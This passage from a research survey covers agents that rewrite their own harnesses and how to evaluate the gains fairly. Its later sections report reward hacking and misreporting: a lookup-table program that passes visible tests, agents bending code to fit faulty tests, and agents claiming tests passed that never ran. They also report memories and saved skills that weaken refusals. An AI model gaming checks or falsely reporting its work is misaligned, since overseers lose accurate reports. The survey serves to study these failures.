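| Hyperagents with a fixed meta agent | 0.00 | 0.213 |
| Hyperagents without an archive | 0.00 | 0.116 |

Hyperagents' lead over the adapted DGM was not statistically significant, but they reached that level without people redesigning the procedure. The zeros for paper review exaggerate the differences. The starting agent scored zero because its answers were in the wrong format, so part of the rise to 0.710 came from correcting the format.

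During these runs, the meta agents wrote code to track scores and keep notes between versions. In one note, a meta agent recorded that version 55 was the most accurate reviewer but rejected too many papers, while version 64 had a better balance. In another, it wrote that the next change had overcorrected, so version 66 accepted 94% of papers. It then wrote stricter criteria for rejection.

To test whether such habits helped elsewhere, Zhang and colleagues moved agents from these runs to a new job, grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. They measured

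$$\text{imp@}k = S(\hat{A}_k) - S(A),$$

where $S$ is the score on test tasks, $A$ is the starting task agent and $\hat{A}_k$ is the best of up to $k$ new agents, chosen on separate validation tasks. The meta agent stayed fixed during this test. With $k = 50$, the original meta agent gained nothing and the transferred one gained 0.620. Transferring the task agent as well raised this only to 0.630, while transferring the task agent alone gave 0.100. The benefit was therefore almost entirely in the editing procedure.

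This is direct evidence of a better improver, but again the starting score was zero because of the output format. The head start also faded as the meta agents kept editing themselves. After 200 iterations, those starting from transferred agents reached 0.640 and those starting from scratch reached 0.610, with no significant difference. The rules for selecting and evaluating agents were fixed throughout. Zhang and colleagues state that their results do not yet establish self-accelerating improvement.

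### Small edits and regression tests

Other researchers dropped the evolving population of self-editing agents and focused on finding faults in a harness. In *Meta-Harness* (2026), a coding agent has access to the code, scores and full execution records of every earlier harness. It chooses which of these files to read, works out why runs failed and writes a new harness, with no formula for choosing which earlier one to build on. With Claude Opus 4.6 as the underlying model, a harness found this way beat the hand-built Terminus-KIRA on Terminal-Bench 2, a set of command-line tasks.

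The detailed records appear to be essential. *Harnesses That Improve Themselves* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) reports that the search stalled near its starting score when the proposer saw only scores or short summaries. Records can also help distinguish a bad harness from a limit of the model. If the model finds the right fix but the editing tool rejects its format, the harness is at fault. If every tool works and all attempts still fail on the substance of the problem, editing the harness is unlikely to help.

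The proposer in Meta-Harness improves another agent's harness. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Harness*, had the same model do both jobs, with small changes and a strict test for each:

1. The agent attempts a set of tasks. The system groups the failures by what the scoring program rejected, what the agent did wrong and how that behaviour led to the failure.
2. The model reads the recurring failures and proposes several different edits. Each one targets a single weakness and leaves the rest of the harness alone.
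3. The system tests each edit on the original tasks and on a held-out set whose records the model never sees.
4. It accepts an edit only if neither score falls and at least one rises. If $\Delta_{\text{in}}$ and $\Delta_{\text{ho}}$ are the changes in the number of passes on the two sets, the rule is

$$\Delta_{\text{in}} \geq 0, \quad \Delta_{\text{ho}} \geq 0, \quad \max(\Delta_{\text{in}}, \Delta_{\text{ho}}) > 0.$$

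5. The system merges the accepted edits, and the next round starts from the new harness.

The starting harness had a short prompt and basic tools for files and shell commands. The table gives the percentage of held-out attempts that passed before and after the edits. AppWorld is the set of tasks in simulated apps on which other researchers had tested agent memory:

| Model | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | SWE-bench Verified | AppWorld |
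|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | 40.5 → 61.9 | 34.8 → 40.9 | 45.6 → 55.0 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 23.8 → 38.1 | 18.2 → 39.4 | 20.0 → 44.4 |
| GLM-5 | 42.9 → 57.1 | 48.5 → 50.0 | 41.1 → 77.8 |

Different models needed different repairs. MiniMax M2.5 often explored for too long and never wrote the required file. Its new harness included an instruction to create a first version early, and a warning after 50 tool messages that it seemed to be stuck. In one task, Qwen3.5 wrote a script, failed several times to edit it and then deleted it. An accepted harness edit added a reminder, shown after tool errors, to create any missing file immediately. In the new run, the agent rebuilt the script and finished the task.

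The held-out scores are somewhat optimistic because the system also used them to decide which edits to keep, and there was no third set of tasks it had never seen. Some of the sets were small, and GLM-5's rise from 48.5% to 50.0% on SWE-bench is one extra success in 66 attempts. Its gain of nearly 37 points on AppWorld is far too large to attribute to small sample size, although the bare starting harness left much room for improvement.

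### A better harness, a better improver and a better model

All these systems found harnesses that scored higher than the ones they started with. Their final scores are weak evidence of which search method is best, because they use different models. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) lists a later system that scored 78.3% on the 60 SWE-bench tasks where HGM had reached 56.7%, but the later system used Qwen3.6-35B-A3B instead of the GPT-5 models. *Elicitation or Expansion?* (2026) compares original and optimised harnesses over repeated attempts, which helps separate new abilities from more reliable use of old ones.

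A better harness is also not necessarily a better improver. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) counts a new improver as better only if it produces better updates than the old one when both start from the same system with comparable resources. The DGM's fixed-editor experiment does not meet this standard. As *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (2026) points out, it compares a whole search in which the improver can change with one in which it cannot. The 11-point gap on SWE-bench therefore shows the value of letting the editor adapt, but the experiment did not test whether later editors were better than earlier ones from the same starting point.

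The few direct comparisons disagree:

- STOP's self-edited improver beat its original with GPT-4, but not with the weaker GPT-3.5 or Mixtral.
- A system called AIDE² compared an agent found by automatic search with one that people had designed, using each as the improver in three runs. The final scores were 0.780 and 0.782, which its developers called inconclusive.
- In *MetaRSI / RSI2* (2026), a rewritten improver raised a system's average score on four benchmarks by 7.2 points, while the original improver added 4.9 to the same system with the same budget.

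Hyperagents' transfer test, the fourth, showed the largest difference. Even there, *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026) notes that two improvers given the same number of candidates may not use the same amount of computation. An improver can get better under some conditions, but none of these experiments establishes that each improvement makes the next one easier over many rounds.

None of these systems changed its model's weights, so none improved the model itself. The DGM's developers suggested that a future version could rewrite its own training script, but considered this too expensive to try. Such an agent would have to find better ways to train models, and being good at editing a harness does not show that it could.

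## What rewritten harnesses add (2026)

Rewriting a harness, like training, can raise an agent's score in two ways. *Elicitation or Expansion?*, a study from October 2026, calls the gain elicitation if the agent succeeds more often at tasks it already solved occasionally, and expansion if it solves tasks it could not solve before. Expansion matters most for an agent that learns from its own successes, because even a rare success on a new task gives it something to learn from. With a good verifier, a user can often get the benefit of elicitation by running the old harness several times.

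### Reading the curves

Both kinds of gain raise pass@1, so the study plotted pass@k against k, as researchers had done in the parallel dispute about reinforcement learning. Suppose the old harness solves a task in 10% of attempts and the new one in 50%. The gap is 40 points with one attempt but only about 3 points with 32, because the old harness then succeeds at least once 97% of the time. If the old harness can never solve the task, its curve stays at zero and the gap widens with more attempts. Curves that converge as k grows therefore indicate elicitation, while a gap that remains at large k indicates expansion.

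Pass@64 does not measure skill when guessing is easy. On one of the study's benchmarks, a model reads a description of symptoms and picks one of 22 diagnoses. Random guessing would find the right one at least once in 64 attempts about 95% of the time, and every system scored about 95%.

### Mostly more frequent success

The researchers had a coding agent rewrite the harnesses with Meta-Harness. They compared each rewritten harness with the original one and with a stronger reference, which was either a larger model or the same model with more reasoning effort, in the original harness. These are the percentages of test tasks solved at least once:

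| Test and number of attempts | Original harness | Rewritten harness | Stronger reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| LawBench, 1 | 18.86 | 44.00 | 27.95 |
| LawBench, 64 | 53 | 56 | 60 |
| Chemical reactions, 1 | 6.25 | 9.64 | 16.94 |
| Chemical reactions, 64 | 28 | 32 | 35 |
| HotpotQA, hard questions, 128 | 70.73 | 70.73–73.17 | 78.05 |
| AppWorld, hard tasks, 128 | 82.54 | 88.89–92.06 | 92.06 |

In LawBench, a model must identify which criminal charges apply to a case. GPT-OSS-20B in the rewritten harness beat GPT-OSS-120B, about six times its size, by 16.05 points with one attempt, but the larger model was ahead with 11 or more attempts.

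Most of the smaller model's gain over its own baseline came from eliciting abilities it already had. Its pass@1 rose by 25.14 points, and 21.02 of these came from 49 cases it had already solved at least once in the original harness. Seven newly solved cases added 4.64 points, and four it no longer solved subtracted 0.52.

The test has 100 cases, and the seven newly solved ones added 4.64 points, so the agent solved them about 66% of the time on average, after failing them in all 64 earlier attempts. That rate is too high to be just luck, so some expansion took place. On the chemistry test, the agent also solved seven new problems, but they added only 0.19 points. Their average success rate was below 3%, which chance could explain.

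### Hard tasks

Over all HotpotQA questions, the rewritten harness raised Qwen3-8B's pass@1 above that of Qwen3-32B. On the hard questions, it added almost none to the number the model could solve in 128 attempts. The percentages are consistent with a set of 41 hard questions. If so, the two rewritten harnesses in the table gained at most one question, and Qwen3-32B solved two or three more than they did.

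None of the 40 candidate harnesses from one search beat the larger model on hard questions at any number of attempts. A later search that included more hard questions raised pass@1 on hard questions from 56.88% to 59.28%, nearly level with the larger model's 59.51%, but pass@128 stayed at 73.17%.

The AppWorld results are better evidence of expansion. If the hard set had 63 tasks, as the percentages suggest, the rewritten harnesses solved four to six more tasks than the original. But the original harness matched the best rewrite's score of 92.06% when the same model used high instead of medium reasoning effort.

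### How interaction can widen an agent's reach

One HotpotQA question required knowing who produced the film *Blow Out*. The original harness made two searches, and the second restated the question. In 128 attempts the agent never retrieved the page about the producer, George Litto, and it reported that the text did not mention a producer. The rewritten harness used the second search to look up the name it had worked out. It reached the page in 125 of 128 attempts and answered correctly in 122.

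If the model does not know the answer already, its chance of success is

$$P(\text{correct}) = P(\text{page found}) \times P(\text{correct} \mid \text{page found}).$$

The model could read the page once it had it, but the original harness kept the first factor at or near zero, so repeating the attempt could not help. In an interactive task, each action affects what the agent sees next, so a better harness can lead it to information that the old one never reached. On LawBench, the prompt already contains the facts of the case, and the harness can change only the examples and instructions around them.

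The original HotpotQA harness also ran a fixed number of searches. A ReAct agent, which chooses each search after reading the previous result, might not have needed this repair.

### Rewriting compared with retrying

A search for a better harness makes many attempts at the same tasks, so some of its reported gain may come from the attempts themselves. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, compared rewriting with retrying on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 command-line tasks. Every method had five attempts per task and started from a harness with only a shell. The table gives average scores for Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini, in percent:

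| Method | Without tests | With tests, pass@1 | With tests, pass@5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 68.2 | 67.6 | |
| Independent attempts | 72.3 | 82.0 | 82.0 |
| Revising the previous attempt | 69.3 | 76.9 | 87.1 |
| Rewriting one harness for all tasks | 67.4 | 69.7 | 79.0 |
| Rewriting the harness for each task | 71.8 | 75.5 | 85.6 |

Even without tests, having the model pick the best of its independent attempts beat both kinds of rewriting. With tests, independent attempts beat a shared harness by 12 points in pass@1, but this overstates the advantage of retrying, because the best of five independent attempts was chosen using the tests, while the shared harness was scored on only one attempt per task. If any success in five attempts counts for both, the gap is 3 points.

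A rewritten harness could still be more useful than retries if it helped with later tasks, because retries have to be repeated for each new task. To check this, Wang and colleagues ran the search on 45 tasks, chose a harness using 10 others, and tested it on the remaining 34. The average score was 63.2% both before and after the rewrite. The test set was too small to rule out a gain of a few points, but doubling the search budget for Claude Opus 4.6 did not produce one either.

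The edits to the shared harness were sensible, such as instructions to produce the required output early and to recheck the task's constraints before finishing, but the agent still failed a core of hard tasks. When the search rewrote the harness for each task, many edits stored the solution to that task instead of a general strategy. For example, the harness for a task that involved counting the tokens in a dataset contained facts about that dataset and the correct way to split its text.

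Rewriting did much better in games. ARC-AGI-3 has 25 public puzzle games whose rules the agent must discover by playing. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 77.5 when it could write its own notes, skills and tools during a game, compared with 43.3 when it kept playing in a fixed harness. GPT-5.6 Terra scored 38.2, compared with 21.1. The score rewards finishing in few moves, but the agents also completed more levels. Opus completed an average of 6.2 levels per game instead of 4.5, and Terra 4.8 instead of 3.5, out of an average of 7.3.

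In one game, Terra misread small symbols on the screen. When it could write only notes, it cleared one of six levels in 1,415 moves. When it could also write tools, it wrote one that compared the symbols exactly and cleared all six levels in 256 moves. The budget limited game moves but not reasoning or use of these tools, so the two versions may have used different amounts of computation.

### Which models benefit

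*Harness Updating Is Not Harness Benefit* (Lin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) separated the ability to write a useful update from the ability to use one. Seven models each wrote updates, mostly skill files, for the same three agents. On each of three benchmarks, the average gains from the best and worst writers differed by at most 3.1 points. On SkillsBench, the smallest writer, Qwen3.5-9B, produced the largest gain.

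The model that performed the tasks mattered far more. On SWE-bench Verified, updates raised Qwen3-235B's score from 20.7% to 40.0%. The weaker Qwen3-32B gained only 4.4 points from 3.6%, and Claude Opus 4.6 gained 2.6 points from 74.2%. Lin and colleagues reported each model's best result with any of three writers, which favours lucky results. Claude Haiku 4.5's gain of 2.4 points came from one writer's updates, while updates from the other two slightly lowered its score. Qwen3-235B's 19-point gain is too large to be explained by this selection, and updates from each writer raised its score by at least 17 points.

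Strong models had less room to improve, but weak ones often failed to use the help. On SkillsBench, Qwen3-32B opened a skill in 25% of its attempts, compared with about 96% for Opus. When it opened one, it followed the instructions 14% of the time, compared with 76% for Opus. For example, a skill for making an audiobook listed alternatives to use if the first speech program failed, but Qwen3-32B got an error from the first program and never tried the others.

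### A fair test

Ding, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Harness-Delta Attribution*, proposed a way to split a harness's gain $\Delta S$ on the tasks used in the search:

$$\Delta S = O + T + G.$$

To measure $T$, they give the original harness as much computation as the new one uses and record how much its score rises. To measure $O$, the part due to overfitting, they disable shortcuts that work only on that benchmark and record how much the new harness's score falls. The remainder, $G$, is an upper bound on general improvement, since some shortcuts may go undetected.

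A rewritten harness gained 20 points on a mathematics test with Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Overfitting accounted for about 11.4 points and extra computation for 5.7, which leaves 2.9. The rewritten harness scored below the original on new problems. Across 21 statistically significant gains, overfitting explained an average of 54% and extra computation 14%. In the most extreme case, Meta-Harness wrote a 503-line program for ALFWorld that solved every game in the search set without calling the language model. The program listed where objects are usually found, such as tomatoes on countertops. Results were better on SWE-bench Verified, where most of the gain usually remained after subtracting the effects of overfitting and extra computation.

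These results suggest four requirements for a fair test:

1. Researchers set aside tasks before the search begins and use them only once, after choosing the final harness. A further test on a different kind of task can expose hidden assumptions. The harness that did well on LawBench allowed several labels per answer, and it carried this habit over to a set of bank enquiries that each needed exactly one.
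2. The original harness gets the same computation per task as the new one, including retries, and the same verifier.
3. The whole search runs several times, because one search may get lucky.
4. A stronger model, or the same model with more reasoning effort, runs in the original harness. The researchers report pass@k for every system at the number of attempts a user could afford, with hard tasks listed separately.

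*Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* examined 90 papers that describe their systems as recursively self-improving. It found that 60% tested on tasks they had not used to select changes, and only 22% checked the results of two or more complete reruns.

*Measure Then Revise* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) came close to meeting all four requirements. Its agent handled simulated customer-service requests. The search used 50 tasks, the test used 65 unseen tasks, and output tokens were limited to twice the original number. Rewritten instructions and safety checks changed the score on unseen tasks by between −3.0 and +0.2 points. New rules fixed a few failures but made the agent do worse on many tasks it had been getting right.

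The search did improve the score when it wrote short programs that chose how much reasoning effort the model should use at each turn, with an average gain of 11.6 points over six complete runs. But setting the effort to medium throughout gained 9.1 points with slightly fewer tokens, and the difference between the two was not statistically significant. When the search started from medium effort, it made the agent worse. Repeating the search also mattered, because results varied between runs. A comparison method that discarded programs over the token limit instead of revising them gained 5.4 points on average, but three of its six runs changed the score by only −2.6 to +1.5 points.

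Rewritten harnesses can also show gains on a strict test. In *Beyond Prompts*, Zhao, Ruan and colleagues (2026) ran their search up to 16 times on each of three benchmarks and scored the chosen harnesses on tasks the search had not used. Their method edited the prompt and added checks on tool calls, such as one that corrected badly formed arguments before the tool ran. The average gains were 14.2 points on a test of calling functions correctly, and 14.9 and 10.1 points on simulated customer service for a shop and a telephone company. On the two customer-service tests, a task counted as solved only if the agent succeeded in all four attempts. The gains there are good evidence that the agent became more reliable, but they could include tasks it had previously solved in three attempts out of four.

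## When the feedback rewards the wrong thing (2024–2026)

A loop that keeps, stores or trains on an agent's successes needs a verifier to identify them. Suppose an agent proposes changes to its harness and 10% of them help. A test passes 80% of the helpful changes and 20% of the useless ones. Out of 100 proposals, it accepts 8 of the 10 helpful changes and 18 of the 90 useless ones, so only 8 of the 26 accepted changes (31%) help. In general, if a share $h$ of proposals help, and the test passes a share $a$ of the helpful ones and $b$ of the others, then

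$$P(\text{helpful} \mid \text{accepted}) = \frac{ha}{ha + (1-h)b}.$$

Because most proposed changes are useless, reducing false passes helps more than catching every helpful change. A test that passed every helpful change would raise the share of accepted changes that are helpful from 31% to only 36%, while cutting false passes from 20% to 5% would raise it to 64%. Requiring each change to pass two of the original tests would also give 64%, but only if their errors are independent. *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (Lu, 2026) proves that a majority vote over independent checks makes a verdict more reliable. But repeated calls to one model judge tend to produce the same errors, so their agreement is no reason to trust them.

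The calculation also treats the proposals as fixed. An agent that sees its score can adapt to it, and may engage in what researchers call reward hacking, raising the score without doing what the score was meant to measure.

### Refining text against a judge

In Self-Refine, the model that wrote a draft also criticised it. Pan, He and colleagues (2024), in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, tested whether people agree with such a critic. They had one copy of a model score and criticise each of 23 college application essays while another copy rewrote it, for five rounds. Both copies and the human raters used the same rubric, which covered grammar, depth, detail and style, with scores from 1 to 10. Three people rated each version, and nobody rated two versions from the same run.

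With GPT-3.5 in both roles, the judge and human raters gave the original essays similar scores. The judge's scores then rose far above the human scores, which fell in the last round. Grammar was the only item on which both scores kept rising. Scores from a separate copy of the judge that saw one essay at a time stayed close to the human ratings, so the inflation came from the loop and not simply from using a model as the judge.

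The gap was clear when the judge and the writer saw the same number of earlier rounds, but not statistically significant when they saw different numbers. Pan and colleagues suspect that two copies of a model with the same context misread the rubric in the same way. The gap was smaller with GPT-4, and human ratings of its output rose in the later rounds.

In another 2024 experiment, led by a different researcher named Pan, a model repeatedly revised tweets to get more engagement from simulated people. Pan and colleagues report that the tweets also became more toxic. The loop would do this harm even if the engagement score were perfectly accurate, because the score didn't account for toxicity.

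Newer models have related weaknesses. *COBALT* (2026) gave models incorrect test cases while they were revising programs. The models could change only their code, so the right response was to leave a correct program alone. Even the latest models in the study often changed their code to satisfy the faulty tests. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) had models play a series of games with a loophole, with earlier games kept in their context. Two of five models never used the loophole. The other three often needed several games to find it, but after using it once, they almost always used it again.

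### Passing the tests without doing the work

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measures how far visible tests can mislead a coding agent. Its 30 tasks range from a small file parser to an operating system. The agent can run tests of each feature separately, while hidden tests combine the features in ways the written requirements already cover. The benchmark measures reward hacking as the difference between the two pass rates.

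In the most extreme case, an agent had to write a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions for a computer. It wrote a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. Later in the same run, it ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler, stored the results in a 2,900-line table, and wrote a program that only looked up answers in the table. This program passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. The search kept it and discarded the real compiler because it scored higher on the visible tests.

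Such deliberate exploits were rare. More often, the agent built features that worked separately but not together. One database passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones, because its commands for joining and grouping tables did not share information. Poor engineering can cause this without any attempt to cheat, so the measure counts ordinary failures along with reward hacking. Both have the same effect on a user who relies on the visible tests.

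The largest gap was 21 percentage points on tasks whose reference solution had fewer than 10,000 lines, and 100 points on those with more than 25,000. Stronger models had smaller gaps, but longer searches did not reliably close them. Adding visible tests of combined features cut the gap from 35 to 9 points on the database task but widened it by 25 points on the compiler task.

*BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) put the shortcut in the data. Agents had to build a model that predicts a number or a label from a table. In one task, rows from the same source, such as a single user, appeared in both the training data and the public test data. An agent could look up that user's past values instead of learning a general pattern, which raised its public score but failed on new users. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were also among the seven agents tested, judged every run. On average,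 they classed 57.1% of the runs as reward hacking. GLM-5.2, a model from outside the group, classed 59.5% that way. The rate was 82.5% on the task with repeated users and 16.3% on a task where the data contained no pattern to learn.

In half of the runs, the prompt asked only for a high public score, so using the shortcut arguably followed the instructions. The other half included a rule against such shortcuts, but the rate of shortcut use was still 54.0%, compared with 60.2% without the rule. GPT-5.4's rate fell the most with the rule, from 62.2% to 37.8%, while DeepSeek V4 Pro's rose from 51.1% to 59.4%. Asking agents to assess the validity of each experiment as they logged it made little difference. The rate was 56.3% with the request and 55.6% without it.

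Agents that rewrite their own code can do the same. In a side experiment with the Darwin Gödel Machine, Zhang and colleagues rewarded versions that stopped inventing the results of tool calls. One version earned a perfect score without solving the problem. Such cheating was more common when the agents could see the scoring code. The researchers connected it to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target.

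### Tests that agents write for themselves

Many coding agents write their own tests before submitting. In *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) found little connection between writing tests and solving the problem. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote test files for 83.6% of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified and GPT-5.2 for only 2.4%, yet Opus's success rate was only 2.6 percentage points higher.

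The researchers then changed the prompt to encourage or discourage new test files:

| Model | Instruction | Solved before | Solved after | Change in input tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Write a test file | 359 | 359 | +9.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Write a test file | 371 | 366 | −3.7% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Write no new tests | 317 | 304 | −49.0% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | Write no new tests | 300 | 291 | −32.9% |

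None of the changes in problems solved was statistically significant, although the data are compatible with a loss of up to 6.4 percentage points for Kimi. The experiment suggests that writing more tests adds little on these problems and can use a lot of resources. It does not show that testing is useless, because the agents could still run the project's existing tests.

Agents can write good tests. In *Can Coding Agents Write and Transpile Unit Tests* (2026), tests by three agents caught, on average, 8.3 percentage points more deliberately planted faults than tests by people. But an agent that misunderstands a task can put the same misunderstanding into its program and its tests. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) describes how Kimi K3, asked to calculate how a material hardens under strain, misread one of the material's parameters and used that reading in both the code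 and the expected results in its tests. The program passed those tests but failed four of five outside checks. In *TDD-Agent* (2026), most of the failed programs had passed the agent's own tests.

Tests can also fail to cover code that happens to be correct. In *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026), an agent correctly tied certain records to a user's account but never tested that behavior. When the researchers planted a fault there, all the agent's tests still passed, but a separate verifier caught the fault.

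Even when an agent runs good tests and they pass, its patch can be wrong. *Done, But Still Working* (2026) examined 893 runs by Qwen3.6-27B at the moment when a test first passed. The patches passed the hidden tests 72% of the time when the agent had run the file or module containing those tests, and 60% of the time when it had run only its own script. Agents also sometimes ignore evidence from their own tests. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) found that in at least 43 of 300 failures, the agent's test output had named a test that later failed in scoring.

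An undetected error does more damage when later work builds on it. *FeatureArc* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) had ten agents extend their own code through two to ten stages without telling them whether earlier stages had passed. Agents passed the tests of new behaviour in 70.2% of stages after a success and 22.6% of stages after a failure. Harder projects explain some of that difference, but in 94.9% of the stages after a failure, the agent never noticed the earlier error. Claude Opus 5.5, the strongest model tested, passed 83.6% of first stages but completed 49.3% of whole features.

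### Skills and memories that grow less safe

A verifier that checks only whether a task succeeded can't detect a loss of safety. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, had a coding agent work through SWE-bench Verified for three rounds and store strategies from its attempts. With those strategies in its context, the agent refused 54.4% of requests to write harmful programs, down from 99.4% before. The share of requests that produced harmful code rose from 0.6% to 20.6%.

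The coding tasks were ordinary, so nobody had taught the agent to misbehave. But the experiment compared an empty memory with a full one, so unrelated coding advice in the prompt might have had a similar effect. A note telling the agent to treat its memories as references and decide for itself raised refusals to 66.9% and cut harmful output to 13.1%, but this recovered only part of the loss.

A single event can also cause the change. Shao and colleagues simulated 100 rounds of customer service and tested the agent every ten rounds. It behaved safely until round 60, when its safety suddenly collapsed. Shortly before, it had received a high rating after granting an unreasonable refund, and it began offering refunds to get good ratings.

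Automatic changes to a harness can have similar effects. A search for a better way to solve HumanEval problems produced a harness that wrote three solutions and combined them. The refusal rate for harmful requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%, partly because the combining step favoured detailed answers, including more complete versions of harmful programs. Adding a safety instruction to that step raised the refusal rate only to 13.1%.

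Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Practice Makes Unsafe*, studied how agents carry unsafe habits from one task to another through saved skills. In one example, a user asks the agent to set up a script that sends private configuration files to an outside address and to save this as the standard method. Much later, another user asks only for the standard setup, and the agent installs the same script.

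The study tested four agent programs, all running MiniMax-M2.7, with several methods for writing skills. Each sequence had nine malicious tasks and nine related harmless ones, followed by three harmless tasks in a new session. Only the skills carried over. All 21 combinations of agent and method saved unsafe skills, 19 retrieved them in the new session, and 15 caused harm there. Harm occurred in 13.1% of the new tasks on average, and in 30.7% for the worst combination. When harmless tasks replaced the malicious ones, the average fell to 1.5%, so in this experiment practice made the agents unsafe mainly when it included harmful requests. In two combinations tested more closely, harm rose from 16.0% to 35.3% after only three malicious tasks, and to 41.3% after nine.

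The researchers' remedy, SafeEvolve, uses a model to find and delete unsafe steps when the agent saves a skill, and retires skills that later lead to harm. These are the results in the new session for one agent program, averaged over two skill-writing methods, in percent:

| Protection | Tasks with harm | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21.3 | 53.3 |
| SafeEvolve | 4.0 | 40.7 |
| SafeEvolve with checks on usefulness | 5.3 | 52.0 |
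| SecureClaw, an existing set of security rules | 4.7 | 60.0 |

All three protected versions greatly reduced the harm, but they differ by only one or two harmful tasks out of 150, so the table does not show which is safest. The existing security rules reduced harm without lowering the completion rate, so a special check on skills may not be necessary here.

### What written thoughts reveal

Yao and colleagues had presented ReAct's thoughts as a way for people to inspect an agent's decisions, and the reward-hacking experiments offer some support for this. In BAITBENCH, a model reviewed the runs that both judges had classed as reward hacking. For six of the seven agents, it found signs that the agent had recognised the shortcut or questioned its method in 88.4% to 100% of these runs. The exception, Kimi K2.5, showed no awareness in 47.1% of its 34 runs.

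A person reading the text could therefore have found most of the problems, although the models did not always describe them as problems. DeepSeek V4 Pro described the shortcut as a successful strategy in 77.9% of its cases. Prasad and colleagues did not apply this test to runs without shortcuts, so it is unclear how often a reader would flag those by mistake.

An agent's text may also mention a shortcut without having caused the agent to take it. Testing for causation requires changing the text and seeing whether the agent's behavior changes. Earlier experiments of this kind gave mixed results. Editing two thoughts turned a failed ReAct run into a successful one, but GPT-4 did better at household games when the thoughts in its examples were meaningless than when they were real.

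What an agent writes about its own work can also be false. *GameSWE* (2026) tested agents that had to modify computer games without being able to run them. In at least 31% of 617 failed attempts, the agent stated in its final message that its checks had passed or that it had verified the work. Those checks may well have passed, since they rested on the agent's own assumptions about the game.

Zhang and colleagues recorded a clearer case while working on the Darwin Gödel Machine. Given a very long context, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote out a command to run a test suite without calling any tool, then reported that six tests had passed in 0.001 seconds and explained what each one verified. The reasoning was easy to follow, and only the harness's record of actual tool calls could show that the tests had never run.
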